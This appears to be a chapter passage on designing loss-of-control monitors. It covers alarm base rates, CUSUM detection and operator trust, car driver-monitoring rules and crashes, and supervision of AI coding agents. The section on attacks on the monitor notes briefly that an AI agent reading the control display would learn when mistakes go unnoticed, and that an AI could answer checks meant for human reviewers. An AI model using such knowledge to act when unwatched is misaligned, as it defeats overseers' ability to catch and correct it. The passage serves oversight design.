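Suppose a supervisor loses control in 1 of every 1,000 one-minute intervals. A detector recognises 95% of these losses (its sensitivity), and its false alarm rate is 5%. Over 100,000 intervals, it would produce these results:

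| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor has lost control | 95 | 5 |
| Supervisor has control | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct. Working eight-hour shifts, the supervisor would hear 24 false alarms per shift and one true alarm about every two shifts.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help. Even if it recognised every loss, still only about 2% of its alarms would be right, because nearly all of them come from the 99,900 intervals in which nothing is wrong. For half the alarms to be right, false alarms would have to be as common as true ones:

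false alarm rate = (0.95 × 0.001) ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.1%

That is about a fiftieth of the original rate. None of the workload classifiers described earlier came close to it.

Engineers had built sensitive collision alarms for drivers with low false alarm rates, but Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) showed analytically in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that an alarm could still mean only a small chance of a collision, because collisions are so rare. The same problem applies to warnings of any rare condition, including loss of control.

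The same detector's alarms are correct much more often where losses are common. If an outside contractor on the night shift loses control in 1 of every 20 intervals, half of the alarms are correct. An organisation could therefore use its detector only in the weak regions of its map of control. This would require knowing roughly how common losses are in each region, and few organisations know this.

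Another remedy is to follow each alarm with a second test. If that test also has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, about 27% of the alarms that pass both will be right. The pair would catch only 90% of losses, though, and the second test takes time. The mistakes may also be related. If a supervisor's unusual pupils cause errors in an eye tracker, they will probably also affect a second test that uses the same camera. A question about the last payment would be a better second test in that case because it doesn't depend on her eyes.

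### Adding up evidence from planted errors

A detector can also reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. Several missed errors in a short time are a stronger sign of a problem with a reviewer than a single miss. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a running score that shows when a run of bad results has become too long to attribute to chance. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

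The examiner first chooses a normal miss rate and a worrying one, here 10% and 30%. Each planted error then changes the score according to how much better one rate explains the result than the other:

- a miss adds ln(0.30 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 1.10
- a catch subtracts 0.25, because ln(0.70 ÷ 0.90) ≈ −0.25.

A miss counts for more than a catch because a worrying reviewer is three times as likely to miss an error but still catches most of them. The score never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 3. Three misses in a row take the score to 3.30, and two misses, a catch and another miss take it to 3.05, so both sequences trigger the alarm. With two catches between the second and third misses, the score reaches only 2.80 and the alarm doesn't sound.

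The floor at zero keeps a reviewer from building up credit that would delay detection of a later decline. Without it, forty catches in a row would lower the score to about −10, and the reviewer would then have to miss 12 errors in a row before the alarm sounded.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the true ones. These averages assume that the score starts at zero:

| Threshold | Planted errors between false alarms (10% miss rate) | Planted errors until a true alarm (30% miss rate) |
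|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 75 | about 10 |
| 3 | about 240 | about 17 |
| 4 | about 700 | about 23 |

Each extra point on the threshold roughly triples the time between false alarms and delays the alarm for a real lapse by only six or seven planted errors. But a reviewer who handles 200 decisions a day, with one planted error in every 50, sees four planted errors a day, so each extra point adds more than a day to the delay. At a threshold of 3, the alarm would sound about four days after the reviewer became careless.

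An employer with many reviewers still gets plenty of false alarms. If each careful reviewer triggered one about every 60 working days, a hundred of them would trigger between one and two a day. As with suspicious logs, the employer could treat each alarm only as a reason to recheck that reviewer's work.

This method suits habits that develop over days but is too slow to catch a supervisor who has just fallen asleep. A similar score could use faster indicators, such as whether the supervisor looked at the log in each ten-second interval. But someone looking away now will probably still be looking away ten seconds later, so treating consecutive readings as independent evidence would trigger the alarm too soon.

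Waiting also reduces lead time. Jones describes the same trade-off for collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. Earlier alerts give drivers more time to avoid a hazard, but more of them turn out to be unnecessary because the sensor was wrong or the hazard went away by itself. Similarly, a supervisor who glances at her phone may look back two seconds later without a warning.

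### How people treat unreliable alarms

People using a warning system may act when it gives an alert and refrain from acting when it doesn't. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, call the first response compliance and the second reliance. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed problems to reduce reliance, although researchers disagree about how separate the two effects are.

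*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect alarm during one task while doing another. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of alarms that were true, the share people followed without checking rose by about 7 points. People checked more often when fewer alarms were true. The estimated rates of checking and of following without checking were equal when about 70% of alarms were true, though the figures on checking came from only three studies.

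In a 1995 study by James Bliss and colleagues, just under 10% of participants responded to every alarm or to none, instead of adjusting gradually to how often the alarms were true. They ignored alarms that were true 25% of the time and responded to all those that were true 75% of the time. Ignoring alarms because so many have been false is known as the cry-wolf effect.

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues found in 2014 that people's response to unreliable alarms depends heavily on whether they can check them. Their participants ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were true between 10% and 90% of the time. When participants had no way to check, most either followed at least nine alarms in ten or ignored at least nine in ten, and they ignored that many only when half or fewer were true. When they could check, far fewer ignored the alarms, even if checking took more effort. But participants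 began to ignore alarms again when their other task became more demanding.

Given that last result, a warning of overload would reach people when they are most inclined to ignore it. Checking the warning is also harder than in the plant, because operators can't easily look up whether they have lost track of something. The warning should therefore give a reason they can verify, such as "nobody has opened the payment log for two minutes".

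In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated that people perform worse with an automated aid than without one when its reliability falls below about 70% (95% confidence interval: 63% to 77%). Designers may be tempted to treat this as a minimum standard for alarms.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, checked the estimate for the US aviation regulator. The regulator wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They used a different method on 12 studies, nine of which Wickens and Dixon had also used, and got 65%, with a much wider confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies found that people did worse with an aid than without one, and both came from Wickens and Dixon's research group. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a limit.

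The 70% figure is also easy to misapply, because it is the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including the times it correctly gives no alarm. The detector in the base-rate example is right in 95% of intervals, well above 70%, but 98% of its alarms are false. Rein and colleagues looked for a similar limit for the share of alarms that are true, but found no reliable relationship between that share and performance.

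*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only if false alarms are fairly rare. This condition is probably a better guide than 70%, though it gives designers no number to aim for. The studies in this literature mostly concern alarms about faults or threats. They measured attention, judgement and task performance, and did not test how people respond to a warning that they themselves have lost control. People may resent that kind of warning more, or take it more seriously.

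### Telling people how certain the alarm is

A graded alarm has more than two states, such as green, amber and red. Suppose the detector in the base-rate example reaches red in half of all real losses, but in only 0.05% of the intervals in which the supervisor has control. Over 100,000 intervals, there would be about 50 true red alarms and 50 false ones. The other 45 true alarms and 4,945 false ones would be amber, so fewer than 1% of amber alarms would be true. People could respond to every red alarm and give amber ones a quick look, instead of treating all 5,090 alike.

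The evidence that adding alarm stages helps is mixed. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey report in *Do We Really Need More Stages?* that earlier research found benefits from three-stage alarms over two-stage alarms with a low threshold, because people responded differently at each stage and were better at telling true alerts from false ones. A fourth stage might bring further improvement, or people might simplify by treating the two middle stages alike. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk note in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that nobody had previously compared alarms with different numbers of stages.

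Schuler describes two less encouraging studies. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues found that four-stage alarms improved on two-stage ones only when the participants' other task was difficult. Each participant completed about 8,000 trials, but there were only six participants. In 2017, Fletcher and colleagues gave people a graded alarm for spotting enemy submarines on a simulated radar. The alarm changed where people looked and how readily they reported a submarine, but it did not make them better at telling submarines from other objects.

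Designers can also tell people in advance how far to trust an alarm, but it matters which figure they give. In one experiment that Schuler describes, people who knew what share of a combat identification aid's alerts were right relied on it more appropriately. In another, telling people what share of real problems an aid detected brought no improvement. This makes sense, because someone who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be true, and an aid that detects 95% of real problems can still be right in only 2% of its alarms.

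Counts are easier to understand than percentages. In 1998, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors information about medical tests and asked how likely a patient with a positive result was to have the disease. The doctors answered correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given numbers of patients. An employer might therefore tell supervisors that about 1 in 50 of these alarms is real and explain why each is still worth a five-second check.

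### Who should get the warning

Warning the operator makes sense when they only need to look up, since they are already at the controls. However, the detector issues a warning because it has found signs that the operator may be unable to respond. A designer can instead alert someone else or have the machine act on its own.

| Response | When it helps | Failure it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the operator | The operator can still react and knows what to look for | A sleeping operator doesn't hear it, and an overloaded one gets another interruption |
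| Alert a colleague or supervisor | That person has the time, knowledge and authority to step in | The newcomer acts without understanding the situation, or each person leaves the problem to the other |
| Slow the machine | A little extra time would let the operator catch up | Work piles up and causes overload later, or the slow machine becomes a hazard itself |
| Move to a safe state | The machine can reach one without help | The stop causes harm, or people have to restart a system they no longer understand |

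An alert helps most when the operator's only problem is inattention. It does little for a supervisor who wrongly believes that the agent checks every account number. She is already watching the log, so she would look at it again and carry on approving payments. The warning has to identify her misunderstanding, which requires a detector that tests understanding.

Alerting a colleague concentrates the false alarms. If one person covers 20 supervisors, each with 24 false alarms in an eight-hour shift, that person will receive 480, or one a minute. The colleague would soon be overloaded too, even though the alarms merely annoyed each supervisor. A designer could send colleagues only the red alarms, or only those the operator has failed to answer.

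Such an escalation has to fit within the lead time. The payment agent's bank releases money after 60 seconds. Suppose the system gives the supervisor 15 seconds to answer an alert and then calls a colleague, who takes 10 seconds to pick up, 25 to understand the problem and 5 to act. If the recall takes another 15 seconds to reach the bank, it arrives after 70 seconds, when the money has already gone. The system could instead hold new payments as soon as the alarm sounds and release them when somebody answers.

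Holding a payment causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so the system can do it even if most alarms are false. Giving overloaded operators more time, as the drone simulation did, is similar. Slowing a car on a motorway is riskier, because the traffic behind it may not slow down. Cars therefore tend to warn the driver first, as the law in some places requires.

Moving to a safe state is the only one of these responses that needs no one to be awake. It is also the most disruptive, and some systems have no safe state. A surgical robot that freezes mid-operation leaves the patient in danger, and a drone that returns to base leaves the people it was protecting exposed. If stopping could kill someone, the designers should require far more certainty before the machine stops, or find another way to keep control. They also need to plan for the restart, because an operator who was out of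 the loop before the stop will remain so unless somebody explains what happened.

A successful warning can look like a false one. If a supervisor dozes off, wakes at the alarm and finds everything in order, the log will show an alarm with no problem after it. An organisation that counts all such cases as false alarms may raise the alarm threshold until the warnings come too late. Researchers could measure what the warnings achieve by withholding some at random in a simulator and comparing how many planted errors people catch with and without them.

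### A display of control

Participants in NATO's Berlin workshop imagined a control status display that would show people the state of their control over a system. Everyone involved could see when control was weakening, including people in different places who share responsibility for a decision. If the display also included forecasts, it could show a manager that the supervisor will probably have too much work in nine minutes.

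In the obvious design, with a green light for control and a red light for its loss, the green light would be almost meaningless. If supervisors have control in 999 of every 1,000 intervals, a light that is always green would be right 99.9% of the time without measuring anything, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that accuracy.

The display could instead follow the workshop's suggestion to look for the *absence* of control, and light up only when there is evidence that something control requires is missing. It could also name what is missing, which helps people choose a response. For example, they would call a technician if the display read "the stop command is not reaching the agent", or a colleague if it read "the supervisor has not answered for 90 seconds".

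If a display shows only the absence of control, people will probably read a blank screen as reassurance, even though the screen may be blank because the camera has failed. The display should therefore show separately whether the monitor is working and what it covers, for example "monitoring gaze and response time; not monitoring understanding". Busy people probably wouldn't keep that distinction in mind, but this would need testing.

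### When people rely on the monitor

A monitor can encourage the inattention it is meant to detect. Operators may let their minds wander because they expect a warning, and managers may give each operator more machines to supervise for the same reason.

Suppose a supervisor working without a monitor misses 10% of problems. With one, she relaxes and would miss 25% if it never warned her. If its warnings prevent 80% of those misses, she misses 5%. If they prevent only half, she misses 12.5% and would have done better without the monitor. The warnings have to prevent more than 60% of the misses for the monitor to help. Testing the detector alone would not reveal this, because it would not measure how the supervisor's behavior changes.

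People become wary of a detector's silence if they learn that it is unreliable. In a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey, people followed alarms blindly about a quarter less often when the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance on silence fell by about as much when the share of correct silences dropped from 98% to 93%. But in the base-rate example, the detector's silence is right more than 99.99% of the time, mostly because losses are rare, so its users would have almost no chance to learn that it misses one loss in twenty.

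Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish two ways an aid can fail for the first time after working correctly for a long time. It can give wrong advice, or no advice when people need it. A monitor that gives no warning when a supervisor loses track fails in the second way, and nothing on the screen draws attention to the failure.

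An examiner can test for this dependence by planting errors while the monitor is switched off, with another safeguard in place to stop any harm. If the supervisor misses a much larger share of errors than she did before she had the monitor, she now depends on it. The company would then need either a better monitor or regular practice without it.

### When someone attacks the monitor

The base-rate calculation assumes that losses of control happen by accident, but an adversary can choose when to cause one. A thief who knows that one supervisor's detector works badly on the night shift will send the fraudulent invoice then, so the detector's average sensitivity is a poor guide to how well it would work against an attack.

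Adversaries can also trigger alarms until people stop believing them. In January 2012, a burglar set off alarms at the National Gallery in Athens several times to mislead the guard, then escaped with paintings by Picasso and Mondrian. Someone could do the same to a team that supervises drones, for instance by jamming a communication link every few minutes so that the display keeps showing a loss-of-control warning. The team may turn the warnings off before the real attack.

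If the machine responds to an alarm by itself, an adversary doesn't need to fool a person. When a drone returns to base whenever its monitor reports an inattentive operator, an adversary can send it home by triggering that report. Making the machine carry on when the monitor fails removes that opportunity but creates another, because an adversary can then blind the monitor and leave the machine running with nobody in control. Designers have to decide which is worse, an unnecessary stop or an unsupervised machine, and the answer may differ between a drone that takes photographs and one that fires missiles.

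Operators also have reasons to defeat the monitor. A reviewer irritated by the checks could write a script to answer them, so the checks should require knowledge of the work, such as the name of the last payee, though a capable AI model could answer those as well. Punishing operators for each alarm would give them more reason to cheat, but offering them a break might encourage them to keep the monitor working.

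The display also needs protection because it shows where and when control is weakest, which a thief or an enemy could exploit. The supervised machine should not have access to it either, since an AI agent that could read it would know when nobody was likely to catch a mistake.

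## Driver monitoring in cars

Car regulations already require most parts of a warning system: indicators of driver readiness, a detector, an alarm and a response if the driver does not react. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out these parts for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. These systems may operate only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original rules limited them to 60 km/h, but amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h. Drivers need not watch the road while the system is on but must stay ready to take over.

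### From dozing off to a stopped car

The regulation leads from an unready driver to a stationary car in five steps:

1. **Presence.** If the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must ask them to take over.
2. **Availability.** The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs have each shown, within the last 30 seconds, that the driver is available. Examples are blinking, deliberate head or body movements, and use of a control that only the driver can reach.
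3. **Warning.** As soon as the driver counts as unavailable, the car gives a distinctive warning. If the warning lasts 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car must issue a transition demand, which is a request to take over.
4. **Transition demand.** The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound or vibration. Within 4 seconds the signals must become stronger and include vibration. The car keeps driving, and turns off any film or game on its own screens.
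5. **Minimum risk manoeuvre.** If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car brings itself to a stop. It may not begin this manoeuvre until 10 seconds after the transition demand started, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car has detected two signs of availability. If the manufacturer uses the full 30 and 15 seconds and starts the manoeuvre after another 10, the car begins to stop 55 seconds after the driver fell asleep. At 130 km/h, it will have travelled about 2 km. Braking at 4 m/s², normally the intended maximum during the manoeuvre, takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. Manufacturers can make the car respond sooner, and they have little reason to wait 30 seconds when a camera detects closed eyes.

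The automation keeps driving during this delay, which would otherwise be deadly. The regulation requires it to handle all situations, including failures, and to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. If it can't keep handling a situation, such as missing lane markings, it has to issue the transition demand at once. For an event known beforehand, such as a motorway exit, it has to issue the demand early enough that the car could still stop before the exit if the driver didn't respond.

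Stopping also has dangers, because the car stops in its own lane unless it can change lanes by itself. If it can, it should stop somewhere safer, such as the hard shoulder.

A driver can show availability by blinking and moving their head, even if they do not know what the traffic is doing. The regulation sets a stricter test for the handover, but it still does not check whether the driver understands the situation. If the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the car gives up control only once it has confirmed that they are attentive, for example because their gaze is mainly on the road ahead.

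Manufacturers must convince the approval authority's testers that the car can recognise an available driver, but the rules on availability set no maximum miss rate or false alarm rate. Industry bodies proposed a further supplement in July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, the supplement concerns information about national traffic rules and the approval procedure, so it would not change these time limits.

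### Whether ten seconds is enough

Ten seconds seems ample compared with the average time drivers need to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, measured from the request, or from the event that made a takeover necessary, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

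The 520 values had a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than this, because each value was the average (or an estimate of it) for a group of people in one condition. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some participants may have taken much longer than their group's average, and that collisions come from these outliers.

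Zhang and colleagues also found that slower groups varied more, with a correlation of 0.82 between a group's mean response time and its standard deviation. If a group of drivers averages 4 seconds with a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds, and their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 3% of them would need more than 10 seconds. A car designed to stop itself would leave these drivers stationary with their hazard lights on. If the automation instead switched off after 10 seconds, neither it nor the driver would be controlling the car.

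Some conditions made much more difference than others. The figures below come from studies that compared two conditions directly:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert* | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

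*\* Five or fewer studies.*

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so a slow takeover doesn't necessarily mean the driver couldn't have acted faster. In the study with the longest average, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took about 20 seconds, presumably because there was no hurry. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. The urgent figure is probably a better guide to how quickly drivers can take over, and the less urgent one to how quickly they will when the car gives them more time.

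Drivers who take over quickly may still drive badly afterward. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, notes that drivers with longer time budgets generally respond more slowly but drive better after the takeover. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, cites earlier work in which drivers who took over from automatic steering swerved further and came closer to a collision than those who had been driving manually. They had their hands on the wheel in time but had not yet regained the coordination between looking and steering.

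Real drivers may take over more slowly than these results suggest. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a takeover experiment tend to expect a takeover. Someone whose car has driven perfectly for six months may respond more like a participant facing the first takeover than the second, or worse. Too few studies reported drowsiness or how long the automation had been driving for Zhang and colleagues to analyse either, yet a monitor matters most when the driver is drowsy or the automation has been driving for a long time. The meta-analysis measured takeover time, which is one precondition of meaningful human control, but not whether drivers chose the right action.

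### Cars that need a watching driver

Most automation on the road is driver assistance, often called Level 2, which steers and controls speed but may need correcting at any moment. Under UN Regulation 171, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, these systems assist but never replace the driver, who remains responsible for controlling the car. The 55 seconds in the earlier example would be far too long here, because nobody else is watching the road.

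The EU also requires a distraction warning in cars with no automation. Its General Safety Regulation applies this requirement to new models from July 2024 and to every new car from 7 July 2026. The car must warn drivers who look down or away for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or for more than 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. At 130 km/h, a car covers 126 metres in 3.5 seconds. Drowsiness warnings became compulsory for all new cars in July 2024.

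| Rule | The driver's job | What the car checks | If the driver doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Stay ready to take over | Seat, belt and signs of availability | It asks the driver to take over, then stops |
| UN Regulation 171 | Watch throughout | Hands and eyes | Warnings escalate, and the car eventually stops |
| EU distraction warning | Drive | Direction of gaze | It keeps warning |

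As of 2026, manufacturers must comply with the two UN regulations to get these systems approved in countries that apply those regulations. The EU's warnings are compulsory even in cars without automation.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes amendments to the rules on driver assistance, under formal review at the UN since April 2026, that would strengthen the monitoring of disengaged drivers. They would also cover manoeuvres that the car begins by itself away from motorways, and periods when it doesn't ask drivers to hold the wheel. A related proposal would allow these hands-off periods on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new freedoms would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. Drivers whose car lets them go hands-free for an hour and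 starts its own manoeuvres may well conclude that it no longer needs watching, even if the manual says it does.

### Hands or eyes

A steering-wheel sensor measures the small forces that resting hands put on the wheel or, in some cars, touch. It can falsely detect hands or fail to detect them. Some Tesla drivers found the company's wheel sensing easy to fool, according to AgriNews (2023). *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews in which Tesla drivers complained of warnings to hold the wheel when they were already holding it. One said that the car had failed to detect a hand resting on the wheel and then disabled the automation.

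The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, published field data on these reminders in 2024. Fourteen people drove a Tesla for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles with its Autopilot driver assistance on. They received 3,858 attention reminders and responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. Someone can nudge a wheel without looking up from a phone, and the institute doubted that the change in behaviour meant more attentive driving.

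Cameras measure something closer to attention, but sunglasses, poor light or a covered lens can defeat them. The best-known field results come from manually driven trucks. In 2017, Michael Fitzharris and colleagues reported on a camera system that detected when drivers' eyes closed. They found that sounding an alarm in the cab reduced fatigue events by about 66% compared with recording them silently, and that also alerting the driver's employer reduced them by about 95%.

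That is a large effect, and it supports sending the warning to a second person. But the study counted fatigue events, not crashes, and one of its authors worked for the company that made the system. Drivers who know their employer is watching also have reasons to change their behaviour that private car owners do not. It is much less certain whether camera warnings prevent crashes in ordinary cars with driver assistance.

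### Looking straight at the obstacle

Even a perfect camera would miss one kind of unready driver. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments in which 106 people on a test track supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to intervene to avoid.

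Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers also explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit an obstacle while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be from 19% to 39%.

Victor and colleagues, who worked for the carmaker Volvo, conclude that these drivers expected the car to act. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that avoiding it was up to them, so an eye tracker and a wheel sensor would have rated them as attentive until they crashed.

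Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, found that drivers in this scenario began steering at similar times for the garbage bag and the stationary car. This makes it less likely that drivers chose to run over the bag because they thought it harmless, which would reveal little about the effects of automation. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded, but only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed.

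If holding the wheel doesn't make drivers respond earlier, there is less reason to require it, which supports the proposed hands-off rules. But a camera that replaces the wheel sensor would have missed the same drivers.

To find these drivers, a carmaker could ask people beforehand what the car will do if the vehicle ahead swerves around an obstacle, but their trust may grow after the test. Victor and colleagues instead propose designing the automation so that it either does not rely on the driver or makes it unmistakably clear that the driver must stay active and share control. Regulation 157 largely takes the first approach, while driver assistance depends on the second.

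### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed. She was watching television on her phone, according to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay emergency braking by one second at that point. The alert to the operator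 sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. This was too late to help, since even the fastest group of drivers in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis averaged 0.69 seconds to take over.

The operator could have seen Herzberg before the alert sounded, which would have given her more time to react. The board concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or lessened the impact. But she spent about a third of the drive looking down towards the centre console, and looked up only about a second before the crash.

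A camera inside the car recorded all this. Uber's managers could review the recordings afterwards, but the board found that they rarely did. Some months earlier, the company had also reduced the crew from two operators to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed. The test car was built on a Volvo that had its own system for detecting an inattentive driver, but this was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. So the indicator was recorded, but no detector used it to warn anyone. A monitor that added up her glances would have had many minutes to raise an alarm. Uber introduced real-time monitoring after the crash.

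Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault for looking at her phone, but the people who removed the second operator and left the recordings unwatched had more time to think about their decisions.

### The Tesla recall

In the United States, the main test of driver monitoring in consumer cars has been a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021 after cars using it hit stationary emergency vehicles. AgriNews reports that the investigation focused on 322 crashes. In 211 of them, the car hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In the other 111, the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road.

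Those 111 drivers may have been as alert as anyone. They mistakenly thought the car was still steering, and a camera pointed at their eyes would not have detected that. A clearer signal of which functions are on might have helped more.

NHTSA judged Tesla's means of keeping drivers engaged too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do. These crash counts show that inattention was common among the crashes the agency examined, but they can't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than manual driving, because that requires knowing how far people drove with it. NHTSA's summary of the investigation, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), records that Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for all its models with Autopilot. In the filing, which NHTSA quotes, Tesla accepted that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla disputed the agency's findings but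 agreed to add warnings, according to Electrek (2024).

The remedy was a software update. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency opened a review of the update on 25 April 2024, less than five months after the recall. By then, at least 20 cars with the update had crashed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). It is hard to judge the update from that count without the earlier crash rate, but the agency's own tests provide better evidence. When testers covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. A driver could therefore cover the camera without getting warnings any sooner than before the update.

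According to Auto Dealer Today, the agency also objected that part of the remedy required drivers to opt in and let them reverse it later. Drivers who most need stricter monitoring are probably the least likely to choose it.

By 28 January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The review concerns whether the update keeps drivers attentive, which installation counts don't measure. Answering that would take data on where drivers look and how often they crash over the same distance driven, before and after the update.

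## Supervising AI agents

Unlike a driver, who supervises one car and can see where it is going, a person supervising AI agents may have several running at once, each taking many actions a minute for hours, mostly out of sight. Nearly all the published data on this kind of supervision concern coding agents, which write software by reading and changing files and running commands.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Users made about 229,000 requests and agents took 2 million actions, or nearly nine per request. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for 20 seconds before it was the user's turn again, but one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. In 48% of Claude Code sessions, the agent passed part of the work to another agent, so a user who had started one agent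 might have been supervising several.

### Actions against reviews

Most of these actions, such as reading a file, need no review. A supervisor has to keep up with the consequential ones, which take up this much of each hour:

review time = consequential actions per hour × time per review

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Suppose a supervisor has four agents, each taking six actions a minute, and needs two minutes to review an irreversible action. The agents take 1,440 actions an hour. If 0.8% are irreversible, the supervisor would need 23 minutes to review those 11 or 12 actions, while spending five seconds on every action would take two hours.

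The supervisor can therefore keep up only if a filter picks out the actions she needs to review. If it flags every irreversible action but also 5% of the others, she has 83 actions to review each hour, which takes about two and three-quarter hours. To fit the reviews into an hour, the filter's false alarm rate has to stay below about 1.3%.

Reviews also pile up before she reaches that limit, because flagged actions don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each review takes exactly two minutes, queueing theory gives the average wait:

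wait = 2 minutes × load ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

The load is the share of the operator's time spent on reviews. At a load of 38%, as in the example with a perfect filter, a flagged action waits 37 seconds on average. At 90%, it waits nine minutes. If the agents pause until she answers, the wait only slows them down. If they carry on, it adds nine minutes to the time before anyone notices a mistake.

The 0.8% figure may be too low for this purpose because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made the estimate by judging each action in isolation. A series of actions that each look harmless can do serious harm, as when fifty small payments empty an account.

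Sending a reviewer more actions to approve can also make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and concludes that it is safest to send her far fewer than all the actions. Suppose five dangerous actions occur in a day. If a selective filter sends her four of them and little else, she catches 90%, or 3.6 on average. If a broader filter sends her all five among 500 requests, she catches only half, or 2.5 on average. The conclusion depends on how quickly attention fades, which the study assumed and did not measure in people.

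### Detecting, understanding and stopping

When an agent does something harmful, three intervals determine how much more it can do:

- **Time to detect** runs from the first harmful action until someone who can respond knows that something is wrong.
- **Time to understand** runs from then until that person knows enough to choose a response.
- **Time to stop** runs from that choice until the last agent involved has stopped acting.

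These three intervals group the steps of the earlier time test and count deciding as part of understanding. Suppose that in a drill, an examiner has an agent take a forbidden but harmless action at 2:00. The supervisor opens the alert at 2:12, works out what happened and decides to stop the agents at 2:20, and the last one stops at 2:23. The intervals are 12, 8 and 3 minutes. At six actions a minute, one agent would have taken 138 actions in those 23 minutes, and four would have taken 552.

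An analyst can find most of these times in ordinary logs, but the time to detect is available only for problems that somebody found. The average leaves out the problems nobody noticed, which makes detection look faster than it is. In a drill, the examiner knows when each problem began and can count the ones nobody detected. An alert that no one opened does not count as a detection.

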